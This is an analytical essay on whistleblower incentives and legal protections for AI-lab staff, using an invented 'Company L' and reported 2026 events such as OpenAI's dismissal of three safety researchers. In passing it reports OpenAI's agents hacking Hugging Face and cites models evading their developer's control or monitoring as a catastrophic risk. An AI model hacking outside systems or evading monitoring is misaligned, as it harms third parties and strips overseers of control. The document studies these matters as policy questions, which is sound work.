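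In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and seek its consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Unlike the signatories of the open letter, the complainants could accuse OpenAI of breaking an existing law, because US securities rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report possible violations to the SEC.

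### Whether equity keeps people quiet

The economists Call, Kedia and Rajgopal looked for the same effect in ordinary companies in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016). They studied stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Bad news is especially expensive for people who hold options. If the fixed price is $8 and the shares trade at $10, using an option brings in $2. If the share price falls to $8, a shareholder loses 20%, but an option holder would gain nothing by using the option.

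Call and colleagues found that companies granted more options to staff below the top executives while breaking financial reporting rules. Among these companies, those that granted more of these options during the misreporting were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

Both results fit the idea that options discourage staff from speaking out, whether or not managers intend this, but other explanations are possible. A company that exaggerates its profits looks successful, and successful companies may grant more options anyway. Generous grants may also attract loyal people, or make staff content and so less likely to look closely at the accounts.

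In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace regulator when American states raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. No single employer sets these benefits, so staff loyalty is a less likely explanation than in the options study. The finding supports the view that what people stand to lose affects whether they speak out, though unemployment pay is tiny compared with an AI researcher's shares.

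Hidden acceleration differs from both cases. News of a fraud almost always lowers the share price, but news that Company L had tripled its research speed might raise it, unless investors expected a government to step in. Company L's staff would therefore have more to fear from being fired or having their shares cancelled than from a fall in the share price.

### One decision at Company L

Suppose a researcher who works under Company L's training-run lead has seen enough learning curves to know that progress has tripled. Every figure in this example is invented.

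She has $6 million in vested shares that she cannot yet sell. Company L could cancel them if she criticised the company or revealed its secrets, because its contracts resemble OpenAI's before May 2024. Another $4 million has not vested. If the company fired her for a leak, she would expect to earn $500,000 a year less for three years, or $1.5 million in all. Her total potential loss is $11.5 million.

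She has three ways to speak out:

- She could leak to a newspaper anonymously. She puts the chance that the company identifies her at 40%, and the chance that the story leads Company L or a government to change course at 5%.
- She could publish the learning curves under her own name. The company would certainly fire her, but readers could check her evidence, so she puts the chance of a change at 15%.
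- She could resign and give a general warning without revealing any figures. She would find another well-paid job, but would lose all her shares, and she thinks the chance of a change is only 3%.

Speaking out makes sense for an employee only if the change it might bring is worth at least as much to her as her expected loss divided by the chance of that change.

| Way of speaking | Expected loss, vested shares unsold | Change must be worth | Expected loss, vested shares sold | Change must be worth |
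|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous leak | $4.6 million | $92 million | $2.2 million | $44 million |
| Named, with figures | $11.5 million | $77 million | $5.5 million | $37 million |
| Resignation, no figures | $10 million | $333 million | $4 million | $133 million |

If a tender offer lets her sell the $6 million first, the required value falls by more than half in each case. The real drop is probably larger, because losing $5.5 million is easier to bear when she already has $6 million in cash.

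The anonymous leak has the smallest expected loss, but publishing under her own name is the better choice because it is three times as likely to bring about a change. If her name and evidence only doubled the chance of a change, to 10%, the required value with her shares unsold would be $115 million, and the anonymous leak would be the better choice.

The required values look impossibly high because the calculation so far leaves out what she thinks is at stake for other people. Suppose she believes that a change of course would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. A 5% chance of causing the change would save four million lives on average, so an anonymous leak would cost her little more than a dollar per life.

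Equity therefore probably does little to deter people from speaking out if they are convinced of the danger and think someone will listen. It is a stronger deterrent for those who suspect something is wrong but are unsure. Many of Company L's informed group would be unsure, because staff find it hard to tell a real acceleration from a run of good results.

It is also harder to silence 400 people than one. If each member of the informed group had an independent 1% chance of speaking in a given year, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one did. If the threat to their shares cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the group's chance would fall to 33%. Their decisions would not be independent, though, because the same contracts and sale dates would apply to most of them. They might all wait for the same tender offer, or all feel free to speak in the week after it.

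### When money frees people to speak

Anthropic's listing will show what happens when staff can sell their equity. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion on 19 November. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) states that about 5,300 employees reportedly held a combined $232 billion in equity. That averages almost $44 million each, about 22 times what Kokotajlo risked, though early and senior employees presumably hold much more than the typical employee.

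Employees cannot sell all their shares at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, twice the SEC's minimum. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

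Trading plans fix stock sales in advance, so staff who use them cannot trade on what they later hear. One purpose of the plans is to let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly, which could increase the number of employees who know about hidden acceleration. But an employee with a large sale scheduled for March has a reason to keep quiet until April. *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, in Financial Express, lists staggered dates that stretch well into 2027, so some staff will have another sale to wait for throughout that period.

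Equity can make speaking out easier once staff have cashed it out, because someone who no longer needs a salary can afford to lose it and to hire a lawyer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, points out that several AI researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. He told Mills that employees had to stay six months before any stock vested, so he left with none. Two months later, Anthropic was about to go public. Coxon saw an advantage in leaving without Anthropic shares, because nobody could accuse him of promoting the company's technology to raise their value. He still held equity in OpenAI, so giving up his Anthropic shares was a smaller risk than the one Kokotajlo took.

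Coxon wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself, but he also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His work gave him a good view of pretraining, though his public warning did not include any measurement of how fast it was improving. His resignation resembles the third choice of the Company L researcher, and it attracted far more attention than the invented 3% would suggest. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development within days. But OpenAI's agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, so the companies may already have been ready to support a slowdown when Coxon spoke.

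Some people with a lot to lose spoke out without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had signed the July letter calling for slower development. Nearly 400 of them worked at OpenAI, according to an account by three former employees in The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

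Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks companies respond to such pressure because many employees sincerely want to do the right thing, and a company whose staff decide it is in the wrong will struggle to keep and hire talent. This gives staff who act together some power over their employers, and a petition with hundreds of names makes it harder to punish any one signatory. But a petition reveals no secrets, and someone who passes on evidence of an acceleration usually has to act alone.

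### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute began over the design of AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a way to monitor them. During the summer, some AI company staff discussed new designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni shared it on an OpenAI Slack channel and later wrote a similar proposal himself. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

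Korbak was a contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating a leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the Signal messages the researchers had exchanged with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. A week later the company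 summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved using Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made in a letter to its leadership.

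The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. On X, they described the reasons they had been given, as NPR reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work, had asked the company to remove that access, and had opened one message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

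The three also denied being the source for The Information's article, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the site. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without OpenAI's findings. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a leak inquiry private, but doing so prevents anyone from checking whether it fired people for a breach or for their views.

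Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI after publishing a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, so they had probably not been there long enough for most of a typical share grant to vest. Dismissal normally ends vesting. Speaking out could not bring back what they had lost, which may help explain why all three disputed the company's account under their own names within about a week.

They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with outside evaluators. But later that month, the company announced it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

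Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), they also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. If this is accurate, staff had raised the right problem internally, and doing so changed little.

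### Leak investigations and the people who stay

OpenAI had been looking for leakers for more than two years before it examined the researchers' phones. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes a job advertisement from early 2024 for an "insider risk investigator". That April, after an internal investigation, the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

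Aschenbrenner gives a different explanation for his firing. He wrote a memo about weak security, shared it with the board after a serious incident, and received an official warning for doing so. He says OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. Mowshowitz relays this account in *OpenAI #8* but draws conclusions only on the condition that it is true. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers.

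AIWI reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's security team had a faster way to trace leaks. It had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and gave it news articles containing leaked information to find out which employees had seen that information. A tool like this is most effective against the leaks that would best prove an acceleration, such as a learning curve that only a few people may have opened. A vague remark that research is moving frighteningly fast would be much harder to trace. Staff who want to stay anonymous therefore have a reason to leave out the figures that would make outsiders believe them.

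If a tool raised the Company L researcher's chance of being identified from 40% to 80%, her expected loss from an anonymous leak would double. If she still held her shares, leaking would then be worthwhile only if a change of course were worth at least $184 million to her, compared with $77 million if she published under her own name. She might conclude that she should either speak openly or stay silent.

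Companies face real threats. Weeks before the October dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to the Free Press Journal. Model designs are trade secrets even by Saunders's narrow definition. Investigators looking for a spy will question some innocent people.

The effect on colleagues is harder to establish. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in showing that the company did harm, and neither could survey the staff. Their fears are plausible, since colleagues had watched people lose their jobs after contact with an evaluator that OpenAI had let in. But the dismissals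 did not stop everyone from talking, as Mills published her account from unnamed insiders less than two months later.

This kind of fear could weaken embedded evaluation as well as whistleblowing, because evaluators learn much of what matters from talking to staff. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules about what employees may tell auditors. Anthropic has partly done this. When it agreed in October to give METR access similar to an employee's, it told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An employee there can tell METR how fast research is moving without having to guess whether she will lose her job and her unvested shares. Company L's researcher has no evaluator to talk to and no such rule.

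## Which disclosures the law protects

Whistleblower laws protect only some groups of people, and only when they report certain kinds of information to listed recipients. The laws forbid employers to punish these people for such reports and let them claim compensation if an employer does so anyway. A report that meets these conditions is called a protected disclosure.

Suppose the Company L researcher reports that the company's models now do most of its research and that progress has tripled. A law would protect her only if it covered her job, this kind of information and the person she told, and if her belief in what she reported met its standard. The kind of information is the main obstacle. Most of these laws protect reports of illegal acts, as the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained, and Company L's faster progress isn't illegal.

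### State laws for employees in general

No federal statute protects whistleblowers at private companies by default, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the research institute LawAI. Congress has instead passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food processing. Whistleblowers not covered by such a law depend mainly on state law, and California's matters most for AI because most leading AI developers are headquartered there.

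Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or to someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation happened. LawAI considers the statute strong but points out that it does not cover dangers that break no law. In its example, a company releases a model even though its own tests show that the model can be talked into giving effective help with a biological weapon. An employee who told the government would have no protection under Section 1102.5 unless the release was illegal, and Company L's researcher is in the same position.

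Courts in most states also bar employers from firing someone for a reason that contradicts clearly established public policy, and this sometimes protects employees who warn about public safety. LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether it will protect a particular warning, so the rule is little help to someone deciding whether to speak.

New York and Illinois protect more disclosures. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It protects a report to a supervisor or public body if the person reasonably believes that the employer is breaking the law or that its activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Employees must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger. In Illinois, LawAI notes, a good faith belief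 in such a danger is enough, meaning an honest belief, which is easier to show than a reasonable one. A researcher in Company L's Chicago office might therefore have protection that a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence would lack.

Both states have also passed laws aimed at the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower protection of its own, but it gives developers new legal duties, and Section 740 protects employees who report breaches of them. Illinois's SB 315 also creates duties under state law, and the state's general whistleblower statute covers violations of state law.

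### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, was meant to fill California's gap for AI. Its main rule, as reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for a protected report, or making a contract that prevents one. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the state's frontier AI rules, or that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk.

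A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Company L, this definition clearly includes the safety evaluator and may include the executive. It probably excludes the training-run lead, the person who allocates chips and the researcher, although all three have better evidence than the evaluator that research has sped up.

An earlier draft of the law gave broader protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The draft that LawAI analysed protected employees and contractors at frontier companies generally, if they had reasonable cause to believe they were disclosing information about a "critical risk". It defined this as a foreseeable and significant chance that a model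 would kill or badly injure over 100 people, or do at least $1 billion in damage, in one of four specified ways. The final law lowered the number of people to 50, but it restricted protection to safety staff and required a specific and substantial danger as well as a catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk in the final law means harm on that scale from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Tripled research speed alone does not meet this definition. Even the evaluator would have to connect the speed to one of these behaviors, for example by showing that the newest model had evaded the company's monitoring and that nobody had time to find out how.

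The part of SB 53 about breaking the rules may be more useful. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of that risk and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it. If Company L promised in its framework to bring in outside reviewers once progress doubled, and then didn't, it would be breaking state law. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of state law, so it would protect the training-run lead and the researcher if they reported this one, even though SB 53 does not cover them.

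That combination is probably the best protection now available to most of Company L's informed group, but it depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If the framework included no threshold for research speed, they would have nothing to report. A company that planned to hide an acceleration would have a reason to keep its framework vague.

An employee covered by SB 53 can sue over retaliation, ask the court to stop it while the case continues, and recover legal costs if she wins. She has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

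Rules about proof matter because companies rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Another California law, SB 497, presumes that punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The presumption doesn't help employees whose reports weren't protected.

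### The federal bill

The main federal proposal is the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, and protects reports about two things:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is "any failure or lapse in security" that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means".
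- An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI "may pose to public safety, public health, or national security".

The person reporting must reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these definitions. She can tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act.

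The definition of a security vulnerability would be easier to use because it does not require danger to the public or evidence about how the company responded. If Company L's researcher reported that thieves could copy the new model, the bill would protect her, and an official who read her report would learn that the model existed. The bill would also have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, if his account of being fired by OpenAI over a memo about weak security is right and the board counted as a recipient.

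A report about research speed would have to fit the definition of an AI violation. The bill covers the "development, deployment, or use" of AI, so it doesn't matter that Company L plans no release. But the researcher would have to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company had failed to respond to it appropriately.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. They say no other federal whistleblower law has this requirement, so courts would need years to settle its meaning. In the meantime, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that it had acted appropriately. They call this a double burden of proof, which is slightly too strong because the bill protects a reasonable belief even if it turns out to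 be wrong. But Company L could easily make the belief look unreasonable by setting up a committee on the pace of research. The researcher would then have to explain why she thought the committee was inadequate without having seen its work.

In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes adding a company's failure to follow its own safety rules to the definition. Her example is OpenAI's reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4o, which staff took to the press. The change would give all American staff a version of the protection that SB 53 now gives Californians at the largest companies. Like SB 53, it would protect less if companies responded by promising less.

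The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. Researchers at an organisation such as METR often test a company's models under an unpaid partnership, and Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect them against that company. An embedded evaluator could have access similar to an employee's and understand the evidence better than most employees, but have no claim if the company retaliated. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

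A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She could win reinstatement, twice the pay she lost, with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

How much an employee could recover would depend on whether "pay" includes shares. The researcher in the earlier example stood to lose $6 million in vested shares, $4 million in unvested shares and $1.5 million in earnings. Suppose she won her case after three years and did not return to her job. If the court doubled only her earnings, she would receive $3 million, or 26% of her loss. If it also restored her vested shares and doubled the unvested ones, she would receive $17 million. Gitau and colleagues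 think the bill probably allows the larger award, but courts have treated losses of equity as speculative, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

Many foreign staff work on visas tied to their employer, so losing a job can force them to leave the country, a problem money would not solve. The bill does not mention immigration status. A worker on an H-1B, the most common of these visas, generally has 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The bill would let her go to court only after 180 days. Gitau and colleagues want the government to grant work permission and a stay of removal while a complaint is pending.

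The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but not from writing an agreement that forbids such reports. Employees who believe the agreement binds them may never ask a lawyer. Gitau and colleagues recommend copying a securities rule that forbids companies from impeding reports. The bill protects no disclosures to the press, but they would also protect people who go public after official channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

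The AI Whistleblower Protection Act also offers no rewards. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. The bill is formally assigned to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, not to Grassley's. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the health committee's chairman to back the bill. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will no longer chair his committee, though three of his five co-sponsors are Democrats.

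### Why a "specific" danger is hard to show

SB 53, the federal bill and the New York and Illinois statutes use some version of the "substantial and specific danger" test. Congress wrote it for federal civil servants, and courts have interpreted it mostly in cases about ordinary hazards.

A leading case began in 2003, when Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and a busy parkway near Washington safe. Her department fired her the next year. In 2010 a federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, when it may occur and how serious it would be. Chambers got her job back in 2011. The danger she described was modest, but it had a specific location and cause, and accidents had already happened there.

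The danger at Company L is almost the opposite. The harm could be worse than anything a court has considered in such a case, but experts disagree about how likely it is, and nobody can say when it would occur. The researcher would have to argue that the speed-up is real, that it will continue, that the company will lose control of the resulting systems or misuse them, and that people will die as a result. If she gave each step an even chance, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain would be about 6%. Many people would find that risk of catastrophe intolerable, but a judge might still call the danger speculative. The same appeals court did so in 1999 when a prison psychologist complained about arrangements for suicidal inmates, because it thought harm would follow only from an unlikely combination of events.

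The word "specific" also causes difficulty, because employees who know of a hidden acceleration may be unable to name the victims, method and date of the harm until there is little time left to prevent it.

These laws require the employee's belief to be reasonable, or in Illinois honest, but not correct. Under the current test, however, she must believe that the danger is substantial and specific. A careful researcher may think only that there is a serious chance of disaster and that someone outside the company ought to check, and describing that uncertainty honestly weakens her legal claim.

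The main alternative would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a company's AI work poses a serious risk to the public, even if the risk is not specific. A court would consider whether someone with the same training and information could have reached the same view. The researcher would very likely meet this standard, since many leading scientists share her concern and she has the learning curves.

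A looser test might also protect an engineer who reports acceleration because their own output of code has doubled, even if the models are improving no faster than before. Staff easily mistake faster work for faster progress, so a looser test would bring in more false alarms, which a small government office could spend months sorting. Employers would also find it harder to dismiss a poor performer who had recently sent in a vague warning, and judges would have to decide which views about the future of AI are reasonable.

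Another objection is that broad protection could expose secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain a rival's methods by hiring its staff, and might help hostile governments copy dangerous capabilities. These harms depend mostly on who receives the report, since a confidential report to a secure government office does not reveal a company's methods to its rivals. LawAI suggests that lawmakers could protect only reports to such an office, which would answer much of the objection. The looser test is therefore much easier to defend for reports to government than for disclosures to the press.

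Lawmakers could also list facts that staff may always report, so that protection would not depend on whether those facts show a danger. If a statute listed a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, or AI systems doing most of a company's research, a researcher would need only reasonable grounds to believe that this was happening, and would not have to predict the consequences. However, legislators would have to choose the facts in advance, and a company could stay just below a numerical threshold.

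### What a stock market listing changes

Some federal protections are meant to benefit investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. They can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who wins a claim under the Act gets reinstatement, lost pay and other damages.

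Courts and officials at first read the law narrowly. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' employees in 2014. This suggests that exactly whom a whistleblower law covers can matter as much as any other part of it.

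The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives double back pay, but only to people who have reported to the SEC. It can apply to private companies that raise money from investors as well as listed ones. Under the Act, whistleblowers can also receive rewards from the SEC when penalties exceed $1 million. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, reports that these payments fell steeply to only $60 million in the SEC's 2025 financial year. The SEC has also brought fewer cases under Rule 21F-17, which bans obstructing reports to the SEC.

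Neither act would protect a researcher who reported only that Company L's research had tripled in speed. But if the company were listed, it would have to make regular statements to investors. If it then told shareholders that research was proceeding at its usual pace, the researcher could report a possible fraud, even though the hidden news was good for the share price. In *Basic v. Levinson*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, a company had denied merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the announcement sued because they had missed the rise in price. Shareholders who sold while Company L was hiding its acceleration could make a similar complaint.

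A company takes less legal risk by saying nothing about acceleration than by making a false statement about it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that an omission violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Other rules require particular disclosures, but none requires companies to regularly report a figure for research speed. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore gave its staff a new protection without making every change in research speed reportable. An employee who believed that one of the company's filings contained a false statement about acceleration would have a case under Sarbanes-Oxley, but one who thought the company was truthfully describing something reckless would not.

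### Trade secrets

Someone who makes a protected report can still be sued over the documents attached to it. Disclosing a trade secret without permission breaks state and federal law and can be a crime. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

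Company L's researcher suspects no violation, so the immunity would not cover her. LawAI defines a trade secret as information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that gains economic value from being secret. That is broader than William Saunders's definition, which included only what would help another organisation copy a system. The researcher's learning curves would probably count as trade secrets under LawAI's definition, and even the fact of the tripling might, if the company could show that rivals would pay to know it.

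The federal bill might not solve this. It protects "any lawful act" of providing information, and a company could argue that handing over trade secrets is unlawful when no immunity applies. The bill's ban on waivers would not help, because it deals with contracts. A court might well reject the company's argument, since accepting it would leave danger reports with very little protection, but the researcher could not be sure beforehand. Her safest course would be to describe what she had seen, leave the curves with the company and tell the official what to ask for. The official would have to rely on her account at first.

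The immunity would be more useful if a law required companies to disclose research speed. An employee could then give the curves to an official as evidence of a suspected violation.

### The European Union

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people than the American laws. It protects workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, former staff, job applicants and suppliers' workers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. They can use the company's own channel or go directly to an authority. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, runs a reporting channel that Gitau and colleagues describe as the world's first specialised in AI.

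The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A person may go to the press if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She may go to the press first if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. If her employer then appears to punish her for the disclosure, it has to prove that it acted for another reason. National laws set the penalties and compensation.

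These protections still depend on a breach. The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble says that, under certain conditions, its duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, but that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Lawyers could cite that passage on either side of Company L's case. If the Act did not cover the company's unreleased model, the wide list of protected people would not matter. The directive also works through the national laws of member states, so a researcher in California could not count on it.

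### If federal law overrode the states

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal whistleblower protections with a three-year block on some state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the block would apply to state rules on how developers build models, but not to state rules on how people use AI or to general laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

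Safety staff in California would then probably lose SB 53's protection. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, because it applies to every employer and does not regulate how anyone builds a model. But it would protect less, because SB 53's duties would be gone and staff could no longer report breaches of them. New York's Section 740 and the Illinois statute would be less affected because they cover some dangers as well as violations.

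How much protection staff lost would depend on what replaced the state laws. The safety rules are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition applies whether or not the developer releases the model, so it would include Company L if its models were that large. Section 1102.5 would protect staff who reported breaches of the new federal duties, as would Grassley's bill if it passed. Staff would still lose protection overall unless the federal duties were as demanding as California's.

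A newer version could matter far more for hidden acceleration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. If it became law and covered a case like Company L's, hiding the acceleration from the government could itself be illegal. The researcher would then be reporting a violation, which almost all of these laws protect, without having to prove that anyone was in danger.

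President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, through an executive order. The order told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some funds from the states concerned, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). It cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it makes SB 53 a less certain protection for an employee deciding whether to risk a career.

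### Secret and government-run projects

The government could take a much closer interest in a company whose research had tripled in speed. If it cooperated with Company L only informally, the researcher's legal rights would not change. But several recipients named in the federal bill, including the U.S. Attorney General, belong to the executive branch, which would already be supporting the project. Members of Congress and California's Attorney General would be more independent.

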